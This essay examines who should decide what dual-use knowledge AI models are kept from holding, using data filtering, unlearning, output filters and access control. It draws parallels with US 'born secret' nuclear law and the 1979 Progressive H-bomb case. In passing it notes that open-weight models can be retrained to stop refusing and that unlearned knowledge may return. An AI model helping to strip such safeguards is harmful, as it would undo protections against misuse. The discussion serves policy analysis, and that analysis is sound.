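# Who should decide what AI systems are not allowed to know

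## What it means to keep knowledge out of an AI system

A large language model, the kind of computer program behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, learns to produce text by processing an enormous collection of existing text. Before a company trains one, its staff decide what goes into the collection. Suppose they find several thousand virology papers in it, some of which explain how a virus enters human cells or which mutations help a strain of bird flu pass between mammals. Vaccine researchers need these facts, but someone could also use them to make a virus more dangerous. The staff can keep all the papers, delete them all, or try to delete only the most dangerous ones. They will rarely have to tell anyone outside the company what they chose.

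Specialists call information *dual-use knowledge* when it can serve both legitimate work and serious harm. *Knowledge removal* is any step that leaves an AI model without certain information or unable to give it out. AI developers already do this for some hazardous subjects, and governments have started to ask for it or require it. There is a large technical literature on how to do it. The question of who should decide what to withhold is much older than chatbots, since states were already withholding technical knowledge from the public long before then.

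### How a model comes to know things

During training, the model repeatedly takes a passage from the collection, predicts the next word, and compares its prediction with the word that actually follows. A training algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly its many processing units influence one another. Whatever the model retains from the text is stored in these weights. Developers call the first and longest round of training *pretraining*. It takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts.

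A model's weights mostly store patterns from the training texts, although models do memorise some passages almost word for word. A virology paper slightly changes a great many weights, and thousands of other documents change the same ones, so nobody can open a finished model, find the paper and delete it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* to policymakers who imagine a model as a kind of database. The dependable way to remove one paper's influence is to train a new model without it, which is often prohibitively expensive.

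*Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?* (Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, 2025) offers a minimal definition of knowledge: a system knows something if it has encoded it in a way that lets the system reproduce it or act on it under the right conditions. By this definition, a model can know virology without having beliefs or mental states. This is a good definition of *stored* knowledge, but a model can also answer from information outside its weights. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts as knowledge any information available to the model, including text in the conversation and documents it can retrieve. A model can *look up* a fact it never stored, using a search tool or a page the user pastes in, and it can *work out* a fact from other facts.

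Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants a model that cannot discuss tigers and removes the concept perfectly, as though no training text had ever mentioned them. The model still has the concepts *cat*, *big* and *striped*. A user can paste in an encyclopedia entry on tigers, and the model can answer questions from it. The user can also ask about a big striped cat, and the model can assemble an answer from the concepts it still has. Deleting those concepts would prevent this, but it would also damage the model's understanding of zebras, which are big and striped too.

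The tiger example also applies to the virology papers. If they are removed from the training set, a user who owns a copy of one can still paste it in and ask for help with the difficult parts, and a model with a sound grounding in general biology may reconstruct some of the rest. Reconstruction can even happen during training. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes models that infer a fact from hints scattered across many documents, none of which states it. Tigers are much easier to define than a laboratory procedure, so the example probably overstates how much a model could rebuild in a technical field. But it does show that thorough removal takes out harmless or useful knowledge along with the hazardous, a loss called *over-removal*. Bogen and colleagues observe that a high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and hardly anyone would want a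 model without high-school chemistry.

### Four places to intervene

A developer can act on the training data, the trained weights, or the model's outputs, or limit who can use the model. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, groups its members' methods in a similar way.

*Pretraining data filtering* means deleting chosen documents before a model's first training, so that it never learns from them. The collections are too large for people to read, so developers rely on keyword lists and on classifiers, which are smaller AI models that sort documents by content. The developer controls the filtering, but others have some influence over which documents reach it. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) describes a supply chain that runs from the people who write documents, through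 organisations that gather web pages in bulk, to firms that sell datasets. Governments have little control over any part of this chain, because data costs almost nothing to copy and is hard to restrict once it is online.

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a developer has filtered its training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how much AI companies disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Researchers can use statistical tests, known as membership inference, to estimate whether a particular item was in a training set, but these tests give weak evidence either way. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on image generators, cautions that a negative result does not prove exclusion.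 *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) argues that a positive result may mean only that the model processed something similar.

Under European Union law, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The official template also covers how the provider processed the data, including what it did to remove illegal content, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. But virology papers are legal, so a developer might be able to complete the template without mentioning that it had removed thousands of them. Full publication is much more useful to outsiders. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) released their data, filtering code and resulting models, so anyone can examine what the filter did.

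*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge or skill. Anyone who has the model's weights can attempt it, but for most commercial products only the developer has them. Many of the methods do less than the word suggests. Bogen and colleagues object that researchers now use it for two different things, removing information from a model and making the model less likely to reveal it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a modest amount of further training may restore what a developer has "unlearned". An ordinary user can't distinguish a model that has lost its knowledge of virology from one that never had it, or from one that was never much good at biology. A researcher with a copy of the weights can train the model a little on the subject and measure how quickly the skill returns. A fast return suggests that the knowledge was still in the model.

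*Output safeguards* leave the knowledge in place and block the answer. Some are refusal habits that a developer trains into the model. Others are separate filters that check questions and answers. Whoever runs the finished product controls these filters, and that may be a different company from the one that trained the model. Because refusals are visible, outsiders can usually tell that a safeguard exists, and they can roughly map its limits by asking many questions. But Shumailov and colleagues point out that when a model refuses to describe one chemical recipe among many, it helps a malicious user find the recipe worth pursuing. A filter also has to recognise hazardous material to stop it, so some knowledge of the material remains in the system.

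*Access control* restricts who can use an AI system's capabilities. A company may check users' identities, or offer more capable versions only to those it trusts. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) discusses a technique that yields two models, one with the dual-use ability for trusted users and one without it. The vaccine laboratory could then use a model with virology knowledge while the general public used one without it. The company normally decides who counts as trusted, though a government could set the criteria. An applicant whom the company turns away knows about the restriction, but a member of the public using the less capable version may not know that a more capable one exists.

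Many of these safeguards stop working once a developer releases the weights. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The developer cannot recall it or choose its users. Separate filters run on the developer's servers and are not part of the release, and a user with modest skill can train the model to stop refusing. The effects of data filtering and unlearning remain in the released weights, and O'Brien and colleagues report evidence that data filtering is considerably harder to undo than changes made after training.

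### Neither a book nor a person

Keeping knowledge out of an AI system differs from restricting books or people, which institutions have long done. When a library withdraws a book, other libraries keep their copies, and a reader who wants it can usually find out the title. A scientist under a duty of secrecy knows what she may not say. She can object to the rule or break it, and she can at least tell a colleague that there is something she isn't free to discuss. Nobody can reasonably demand that she forget it, because people can't forget on demand. Aslam and colleagues observe that machines are different in this respect. A developer can, at least in principle, retrain a model from scratch without the unwanted material, so the public may be entitled to demand of AI companies a kind of forgetting that it could never demand of a person.

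Scale is another difference, because a decision about a widely used model reaches all of its users at once. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, almost a billion people used general-purpose AI in their daily lives by early 2026. If the developer deletes the virology papers, a hospital doctor and a would-be poisoner lose the same help, and the doctor may never notice. The model may give a thin answer, or a fluent but wrong one, since current systems still sometimes fabricate information. The doctor will probably attribute this to the ordinary limits of AI. Asking the model about the gap is unlikely to help, because its weights contain no list of what the developer left out.

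Removing knowledge from an AI system is in one respect milder than suppressing a book, because the papers stay in their journals and their authors can keep publishing and talking about them. How much this helps depends on how people look for information. A gap in a chatbot's knowledge is only a nuisance for a specialist who reads the journals anyway, but for someone who relies only on the chatbot, it is close to a gap in what they can find out at all.

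### Three questions for whoever decides

The Carnegie Council's *Who Decides Who Decides What Conversations Are Allowed About Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) takes up the question "who decides who decides?" from David Post's book on the internet. Post thought that the people who choose the decision-makers hold more power than the decision-makers do. In the case of the virology papers, his question shifts attention from whether the deletion was justified to whether the person who ordered it had the authority to do so.

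*Legitimacy* means that those bound by a decision have good reason to accept the decider's right to make it. That right might come from a statute, a contract, ownership or recognised expertise, and some of these justify a wider range of decisions than others. A company that owns a model has a fair claim to decide what its own product does. Its claim looks weaker when the result is that vaccine researchers everywhere have worse tools, and weaker again if the company tries to settle how much biological risk a society should accept. Legitimacy is also separate from whether the decision is right. A company could make an excellent choice about virology that it had no right to make alone. The distinction is useful because people disagree about which material is harmful. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of racist text, which a developer may want to delete but a model may need in order to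 recognise racism. They decline to prescribe a universal definition of harmful material, and ask developers to be publicly accountable for how they arrive at their own.

*Oversight* is the power of someone other than the decider to see, question and reverse a decision. A journalist who learns of a filter can question it but not reverse it. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that developers above a certain threshold disclose their datasets to a third-party evaluator, which would let the evaluator see the decision but wouldn't necessarily give them any power over it. How easily a decision can be reversed also depends on where the developer intervened. An operator can quickly switch off a separate output filter, but restoring papers deleted before pretraining may mean training the model again, so a check is more useful before training. Full openness is risky because the people the deletion was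 meant to hinder could use a public list of the deleted papers to find them. Some secrecy about the details is therefore defensible, but it doesn't follow that only the decider should see them.

*Mission creep* is the spread of a control to subjects or purposes for which it was not introduced. Over-removal can look similar from outside, but it happens without a change of purpose, as when a developer trying to delete dangerous virology also deletes some harmless immunology. Knowledge removal seems especially open to mission creep because the same tools can be used on any subject. Once a company has built a classifier and a process for deleting whatever it flags, extending the process to another topic may need only a new set of examples. Bogen and colleagues note that proposals for unlearning already range over privacy, copyright and safety. Some extensions will be justified, so it also matters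 whether anyone had to defend the new purpose openly, or whether the control spread unquestioned because the tool already existed.

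## Nuclear information that American law treats as secret from the start

Since 1946, United States law has treated some technical knowledge as secret from the moment someone creates it, before any official has seen it. The legal term for this knowledge is *Restricted Data*, which covers most of what anyone could know about making a nuclear weapon, no matter who knows it. Such information is called *born secret* or *born classified*. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that first ran the system, worked on this assumption for years before it had a name.

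### From physicists' self-censorship to an act of Congress

Physicists were the first to withhold nuclear information. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and within months several refugee scientists in America feared that Nazi Germany would use the discovery to build a bomb. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, began asking colleagues to hold back their results. This first attempt failed, and the government took little interest, according to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of his history of American secrecy. In April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they felt necessary. By June they had a committee that reviewed papers on fission before publication. Journals eventually printed the withheld papers with their original dates so that the scientists kept the credit.

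It is hard to say whether withholding papers helped. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite themselves, got the wrong answer, and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. But early in 1942 a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, noticed that the leading Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

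The Army took over the work in 1942, as the Manhattan Project, and treated everything about it as secret, including its existence. When the war ended, Congress had to decide how much of this secrecy to keep. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, in December 1945, leaned towards openness. It separated "basic scientific" information, which anyone could publish, from "related technical" information, which a new commission could restrict. Many prominent nuclear scientists wanted basic research kept free of government control, and Enrico Fermi warned that the country would otherwise lose its scientific lead.

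McMahon's committee gave up the distinction after almost four months of hearings and closed sessions. Its members couldn't find a workable line between the science of the atom and its uses. In early 1946 they also learned of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada, and they doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 gave enough protection. They renamed the relevant section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and used a single broad category. Some members of the House wanted to go further and return the whole project to the military for five years. The bill survived one crucial motion by nine votes, and President Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

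The senators behind the category did not expect it to work for long. In their report, they described the secrets as matters of science that other nations "can and will discover", and conceded that the protection grew weaker by the day. This is a good argument for a short period of secrecy, but Congress created a category with no expiry date.

### How the law works

Congress replaced the 1946 Act with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which is still in force. Restricted Data now means "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

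The definition depends only on subject matter, so information is covered without anyone having to mark it. A new idea about weapon design is Restricted Data as soon as someone has it, and it stays that way until an official declassifies it. According to Quist, the government can only remove information from this category, not add to it.

Ordinary classification rests on a presidential executive order, and information stays open until an authorised official decides that it meets the order's test. The government must also own the information, control it, or have had some part in producing it. Restricted Data needs no such link to the government. *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) newsletter Secrecy News, gives the example of a private citizen who thinks of a bomb design and scribbles it on a napkin, which the government could in principle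 claim.

In practice, the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification eventually decides whether new information stays secret. Under the department's regulations, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition is presumed to be Restricted Data, and is therefore secret, until the director rules on it. The director considers, among other things, how widely known the information is, whether it would help terrorists or a hostile state, and how the public would benefit from it. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director must not classify the information. Quist, writing about an earlier version of this rule, doubted that the Act gives officials this much discretion.

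Officials can remove information from the category only by applying a test that Congress relaxed in 1954. Under the 1946 Act, the Commission could release only what anyone could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security". The U.S. Code's *Control of Information* now requires release when publication would pose no "undue risk", which lets officials weigh a small danger against a benefit. The Defense Department must agree to the release of data on the military use of weapons, and the president settles disputes. The two departments can also move such data into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name but open to military staff with ordinary clearances.

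Leaked information stays classified. If a physicist with a clearance reads what looks like a weapon secret in a magazine, the regulations forbid her to confirm that it is accurate or even that it is classified.

The Act punishes people for what they do with Restricted Data, not for thinking of it, and the penalty depends on their state of mind. As the Act stood in 1980, someone who communicated the data with intent to injure the United States, or to give a foreign nation an advantage, faced up to life in prison. (The 1954 Act had allowed the death penalty if a jury recommended it.) Someone who had only "reason to believe" that others would use it in that way faced up to ten years. The second standard is much easier to meet, because a writer who wants only to inform American readers knows that foreign governments can read American magazines too.

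The Attorney General can also ask a court for a *prior restraint*, an order that forbids a disclosure before it happens. The government obtained one against a magazine in 1979.

### What the government let go, and what it kept

The five-member Commission took charge in January 1947 and inherited hundreds of thousands of secret documents. It released little for more than a year. In August 1948 it opened mathematics, instruments and most research in physics and biology, but kept secret anything on fission, weapons or the properties of elements above atomic number 90. This still ruled out open work on uranium, plutonium and reactors.

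By 1953 companies wanted to build power reactors, but the broad definition of Restricted Data was in their way. Oscar Ruebhausen, speaking for a committee of New York lawyers, urged Congress to reverse the presumption of secrecy, so that atomic data would be "born free" except for a few subjects such as weapons and anything else the Commission could show to be dangerous. Congress instead left the definition almost unchanged in the 1954 Act, but let companies see Restricted Data if they accepted the Commission's security rules. A clause in the House bill would have ended secrecy after three years unless officials found a specific reason to renew it, but it did not become law.

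In 1956 a panel that advised Congress on peaceful uses of atomic energy recommended limiting the born-classified rule to weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission replied that this would move decisions about reactor secrets from a civilian agency to the military. That was a reasonable worry about who should hold the power, but it didn't address the panel's complaint that the power covered too much.

Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told Congress in 1957 that in practice only the officials of the declassification division knew for certain what was no longer secret. He said other people dared to publish only what they knew to be stale.

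The category shrank, mostly because officials released one subject after another. Congress split up the Commission in a reorganisation that took effect in 1975, and its power over Restricted Data passed to the Energy Department in 1977. The department's current rules list what officials presume to be open, in a subpart of the Code of Federal Regulations titled *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* (Restricted Data and two categories derived from it). The list includes basic science and civilian power reactors, but not the technology for enriching uranium. Detailed weapon designs are still presumed secret, even for retired weapons.

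While the main category narrowed, Congress added lower tiers. In 1980, at the request of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian plants, it authorised restrictions on disclosing the security plans of private nuclear operators. Legislators argued over how likely harm had to be before officials could withhold information. They settled on disclosure that "could reasonably be expected to have" a significant adverse effect. They rejected "could have", which would have let officials withhold almost anything, and "is likely to", which would have required better than even odds of harm.

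A year later Congress gave the Energy Department its own tier, now called *Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information*. The regulation *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* applies it to the design of nuclear facilities, the security measures that protect them, and weapon information that was once Restricted Data. Weapon information can therefore be declassified and still be kept from the public. Information in this tier is not protected from the start, however, because the Secretary of Energy must first determine that disclosure could reasonably be expected to do significant harm.

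### Information the government never owned

Congress defined Restricted Data when nearly all nuclear knowledge belonged to the government. In 1947 the Attorney General told the Commission that Congress had probably meant the definition to cover private work as well, but he admitted that the text was unclear and suggested adding words such as "whatever the source or origin". The Commission passed his letter to Congress, which did not act on it. The ambiguity hardly mattered for a decade, because the companies that handled Restricted Data did so under contracts or permits that bound them to secrecy anyway.

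In 1960 several companies proposed to study the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium that might fit in a small plant and be easy to hide. The Commission applied its security terms to them even if they had never asked for government data. Its staff then spent five years drafting a regulation, called Part 26, that would openly assert its control over private information. Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, objected in 1965 that this was a drastic step and that the Act would have mentioned it specifically if Congress had intended it. The Commission's lawyer, Franklin Parks, answered that Barrett was overlooking how anxious Congress had been in 1946 to protect the secret of the bomb. The Justice Department eventually accepted a draft without criminal penalties, but the New York City Bar Association called the legal basis "fragile support" for such a limit on private people.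 The House Committee on Government Operations found that the commissioners were still unconvinced in January 1969, sent the question out for more legal advice, and never issued the rule.

The Commission went back to negotiating contracts in which a company agreed to restrictions and received no money. Its General Counsel had earlier described this kind of bargaining as an inappropriate way to govern.

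Often the Commission only had to ask. In 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop their centrifuge research, and all four did. Because people complied, judges almost never had to decide whether the government had the power it claimed.

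In 1998, after public interest groups had criticised the idea of private Restricted Data, the Energy Department restricted how it could classify such information. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may classify privately generated information, the decision must be in writing, and the department must announce it publicly. The first announcement, in June 2001, concerned SILEX, a process for enriching uranium with lasers. The Australian company Silex Systems had been developing it since 1992, and an American firm, USEC, had bought the rights to evaluate and develop it in 1996. In the Federal Register (2001), the department reported that the Secretary had classified "certain elements" of the process, but did not identify them.

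An official described the SILEX decision to Secrecy News as "non-adversarial", and the owners did not contest it. A firm that hopes to sell enriched uranium has its own reasons to hide its methods, so we can learn little from the case about what would happen to an inventor who wanted to publish. Although the process was secret, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build a SILEX plant in North Carolina, despite arguments from the FAS and others that the technology could help weapons spread.

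Nobody seems to have a full count of the private cases. Secrecy News once called SILEX unique and later corrected itself. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who ran the department's Office of Classification, recalled at least one other case, a different method of separating isotopes with lasers. His predecessor, Bryan Siebert, remembered that officials had also treated some of the laser fusion work of a private company, KMS Fusion, as classified in the early 1970s. Weston-Dawkes also pointed to a 1972 public notice directing "any person" working on isotope separation to inform the Commission once a process had been shown to work, so that it could advise them on secrecy.

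### Did the government classify a student's bomb?

The most famous private bomb designer was John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who in 1976 designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. He wanted to show that the government should guard plutonium more carefully, because if a physics student who called himself below average could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could. People often say that the government classified his paper. Zhang and Henderson make this claim in *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post about whether the Atomic Energy Act applies to AI models, and say that distributing the paper became illegal.

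Their post cites no record of such a decision. Quist's list of disputes over private data does not include Phillips, and neither of the two classification directors mentioned him to Secrecy News. These omissions are only weak evidence against the claim, since Quist's list also leaves out the second laser process. The lack of a public announcement is not evidence against it, because the department did not have to make one until 22 years later.

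The claim also gets the law slightly wrong. If Phillips worked out something within the definition that the government had not released, it was Restricted Data as soon as he wrote it down, without any official having to act. If he only restated declassified facts, it probably wasn't, although the government has argued that public facts can become secret when someone combines them in a new way. The paper may well have contained Restricted Data, but there is no proof that an official ever formally classified it, and writers should stop repeating that as fact.

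### Who chose the category, and who can find its edge

Restricted Data has a strong claim to *legitimacy* because an elected legislature held hearings, listened to the scientists who would be bound, changed the bill and voted. The claim is weaker for people with no tie to the government. The New York lawyers pointed out in 1967 that control of private data "was not a clearly identified issue" when Congress passed either Act.

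*Oversight* is weaker still. Anyone with access to Restricted Data may challenge its classification, but the final appeal is to another official of the same department. Members of the public may propose that the department declassify something, provided they can describe it. Only people with a need to know may see the detailed classification guides. The public lists are a starting point, but under the Code of Federal Regulations they do not settle whether any new piece of information is secret. A physicist outside government can therefore learn that information about reactors is generally open and that bomb designs are secret. If her idea lies somewhere in between, she has to show it to the department to find out whether it is secret, and if it is, she may lack the clearance to keep her own notes.

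The 1998 limits on classifying private work are less secure because they are in the Department of Energy's regulations and not in the Act. The department's *Zero Based Regulating*, a rule published in May 2026, attaches conditional expiry dates to a long list of regulations, including the part that contains these limits. If that part lapsed, private ideas could still be born secret, but the department's own rules would no longer require it to obtain a Secretary's signature or tell the public.

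As for *mission creep*, the range of secret subjects has shrunk a great deal since 1946, but the government now claims control over the ideas of more people. Congress voted for the lower tiers. It could have settled the status of private inventors in 1947, when the Attorney General's letter arrived, but twenty years later it had neither confirmed nor rejected the Commission's reading.

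## The Progressive case of 1979

In March 1979 a federal judge ordered a small political magazine, *The Progressive*, not to publish an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had never held a security clearance, and the government did not accuse him of stealing anything. It argued that the article contained Restricted Data, and that the Atomic Energy Act applied even though a private citizen had put the information together himself.

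### From a reporting assignment to a court order

*The Progressive* was a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors, Erwin Knoll and Samuel Day, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland to look into the secrecy around American weapons production. Morland had a degree in economics and five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. He spent six months reading published material, visiting weapons plants and interviewing government employees. The Energy Department permitted the visits, and he usually told people who he was and what he was writing. When a congressman passed on some of his questions about plutonium, the department classified the questions. Morland never saw a classified document, though one of the people he interviewed may have inadvertently revealed something secret. Morland later wrote in an essay that his article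 was a challenge to nuclear secrecy's "justification and utility".

Day sent drafts to outside readers. One copy reached George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who urged the magazine to drop the article and, when it refused, sent his copy to the Energy Department. Judge Robert Warren's ruling, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), describes the department's dealings with the magazine. On 27 February the department received the article from Day himself, with a letter asking it to check the technical accuracy. Two days later its general counsel telephoned to say that the article contained Restricted Data and that publishing it would injure the United States. Duane Sewell, an assistant secretary, then met the editors and offered to help them rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could appear. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that it would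 publish everything unless the government promptly obtained a court order. The government sued the next day.

Department witnesses later told the House Committee on Government Operations that the law does not require private writers to submit their work for clearance. Officials therefore depend on authors to come forward, or on readers like Rathjens to alert them. Day's request for a fact-check ended in a lawsuit, so later writers had good reason not to make similar requests.

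Madison's only federal judge was a friend of the magazine and stepped aside. Warren, who sat in Milwaukee, took the case and on 9 March issued a temporary restraining order, which blocked the article until he could hold a proper hearing. At the hearing on 26 March, he proposed that two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge, all with security clearances, spend ten days trying to negotiate the deletions. The editors refused. Their lawyer, Earl Munson, told the court that they would not bargain over their right to publish, according to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the Press. Warren then issued a preliminary injunction, which barred publication until a full trial.

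### What the government had to prove

Warren's order was a prior restraint, which English and American lawyers have long thought worse than punishment after publication. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, defined the liberty of the press as freedom from "previous restraints", and objected that a licensing system makes one man the judge of every disputed question. A writer prosecuted after publication has at least had her say, and the public can read the text and decide whether it deserved punishment. If a court blocks publication, the public can't read the text to judge whether the order was necessary. American courts therefore start from a heavy presumption that any prior restraint is unconstitutional.

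The Supreme Court has never clearly defined the exceptions to the presumption. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) it struck down an order against a newspaper, but remarked that a government at war could surely stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troop ships. Forty years later the government tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam, and lost, six to three. The court's unsigned opinion said little more than that the government had not met its heavy burden, and the justices gave their reasons in separate opinions. The House Committee on Government Operations later compared those opinions.

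Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed a restraint only if disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Lawyers usually treat his phrase as the Pentagon Papers test. Justice William Brennan was stricter, requiring proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause a catastrophe, not just a prediction that it might. Justice Byron White believed that the papers would do real harm, but voted against the government because Congress had not authorised such an order. He left open what he would do if Congress passed an express and suitably limited law. The Atomic Energy Act, which provided for court orders, seemed to give the government the authorisation it had lacked in 1971.

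### How Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers

Warren observed that the Pentagon Papers contained historical material, some of it twenty years old, and that the government had shown little danger from publishing them beyond embarrassment. His description makes the 1971 case sound easier than it was, given that White was "confident" the disclosure would do substantial damage. Warren put more weight on the statute, which he called the most vital difference between the cases.

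The magazine's lawyers said the Act was not the express and limited law that White had in mind. It forbids people to communicate, transmit or disclose Restricted Data, but does not mention publishing. Two legal scholars, Edgar and Schmidt, searched its legislative history in 1973 and found nothing that settled the point. The lawyers also argued that the Act covered so much that an ordinary citizen could not tell what was forbidden. Warren rejected these arguments in a few sentences, holding that the three verbs include printing in a magazine and that the Act was neither vague nor too broad as applied to this case. He added that he would have granted the injunction even without a statute, which makes it harder to see why the statute mattered so much.

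Warren was just as brief about intent. The government relied on the easier of the Act's two standards, "reason to believe". Knoll had sworn that he was "totally convinced" the article would benefit the country. Warren did not call him insincere, but found that the defendants had reason to believe it would do harm, and mentioned only his own study of the documents. Zhang and Henderson read him as assuming intent once he found the information potentially injurious. If they are right, the intent requirement protects hardly anyone, since a patriotic writer with dangerous facts is in the same position as a malicious one. The department's warnings to the editors might have been a better basis for the finding, but Warren did not say he relied on them.

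The hardest question was how much harm the article would do. Warren accepted that it was probably not a "do-it yourself" guide, because a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people, but he thought it "could possibly" help a medium-sized country build one faster. This fell far short of Brennan's standard of inevitable catastrophe, so Warren relied on what he called the disparity of risk. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it might lead to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. He concluded that the article was comparable to news of troop movements in wartime.

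This is a serious argument, and people who worry about irreversible harm from other technologies still reason in much the same way. But Warren never estimated how likely the harm was. Before anyone died, a foreign government would have to learn something from the article that it could not learn elsewhere, decide to build the bomb, succeed, and then use it. He weighed this chain of possibilities against a certain injury to the magazine and based his decision on the size of the worst outcome. A government could defend almost any restraint on weapons information this way, which leaves very little of the presumption against prior restraint. The press lawyer Floyd Abrams told the House committee that it was constitutionally unacceptable to let the government prove only that material was restricted, without meeting Stewart's test.

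Warren also saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He was surely right about most debates. But Morland claimed that the secrecy protected very little, and the details were his evidence.

### Can public facts add up to a secret?

The magazine's main defence was that everything in the article was already public. The government disputed this and also argued that, even if the separate facts were public, it could classify what a writer made by combining them.

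The strongest form of this argument is about selection. Warren found that the public literature contained several possible designs but no correct description of the American one. A physicist who had read all of it would still not know which design was right, and a weapons programme can lose years on a wrong one. Someone who picks out the right pieces and fits them together therefore gives readers information that is in none of the sources. Warren pointed out that in the late 1930s French physicists had missed a seemingly elementary point about chain reactions, and that no other physicist noticed for about a year. He also noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the United States first exploded one.

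The physicist Hans Bethe gave evidence for the government, although the Atomic Energy Commission had censored his own article on the hydrogen bomb in 1950. Ray Kidder, who designed nuclear weapons at the Livermore laboratory in California, became the most important expert on the other side. They argued the question in private letters during 1979, which Morland (2002) published as *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence*. Bethe conceded that relevant material had appeared in print, but it was scattered, and he thought the most creative scientists seldom read the sort of journal that carried it. He compared the earlier disclosures to a slow leak and Morland's article to a blow-out. He worried most about countries such as South Africa and Argentina, whose physicists were competent but might not find the main idea on their own.

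Kidder answered that the chance of finding the secret in published articles depends on who is looking. A country needs an atomic bomb before it can build a hydrogen bomb, so any plausible candidate already has good physicists. A government that seriously wanted the weapon would have a team of them search the literature systematically. Kidder rated the chance that such a team would miss the key articles, or fail to understand them together, as nil. He said officials could not call the secret vital and also assume that foreign governments would search for it like amateurs.

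An estimate of nil is too confident. Bethe pointed out that France had excellent physicists and badly wanted the hydrogen bomb, yet by his count took ten years to get from its first atomic bomb to a thermonuclear test. Kidder replied that there might have been other reasons for the delay, and that the French did not have the publications of the 1970s. Morland's success supports Kidder, since a state could surely do what an economics graduate did in six months. But Morland had toured American weapons plants, and Bethe doubted that the plants would have admitted a visitor from South Africa.

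In his last note to Kidder, Bethe conceded that Kidder was right about two of the published articles, though not about the French. Kidder took this as an admission that the secret had been out for years. The note is only a few lines long, and Bethe was more likely conceding the point about what the two articles contained than about what a foreign team would have concluded from them.

The legal precedents were also divided. In 1945 a federal appeals court had ruled in favour of a man named Heine, who had sent Germany a digest of the American aircraft industry compiled from magazines, catalogues and conversations. The court held that the Espionage Act did not cover information that anyone could lawfully collect. The ruling helped the magazine, because Heine had also selected and arranged public facts, and for a much worse purpose. The government relied on *Knopf v. Colby*, a 1975 appeals ruling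 that classified information does not become public until an official discloses it. The judges reasoned that readers discount rumours but believe someone in a position to know.

### The reports on the library shelves

After the injunction, Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, found a government report on weapons development on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. A second report had been there too. Officials had declassified both by mistake, and for several years any visitor could have read them. Both sides agreed that one of the reports contained all three concepts that the government had called the essential secret of the bomb.

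The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, and on 15 June he refused, in a second ruling also titled *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He wrote that officials had removed the reports as soon as they noticed the error, and that declassifying them by mistake did not legally put them in the public domain. He could not tell from the evidence about who had used the library whether foreign scientists or agents had obtained the information. He also found recent newspaper and magazine articles about the bomb too vague and speculative to matter.

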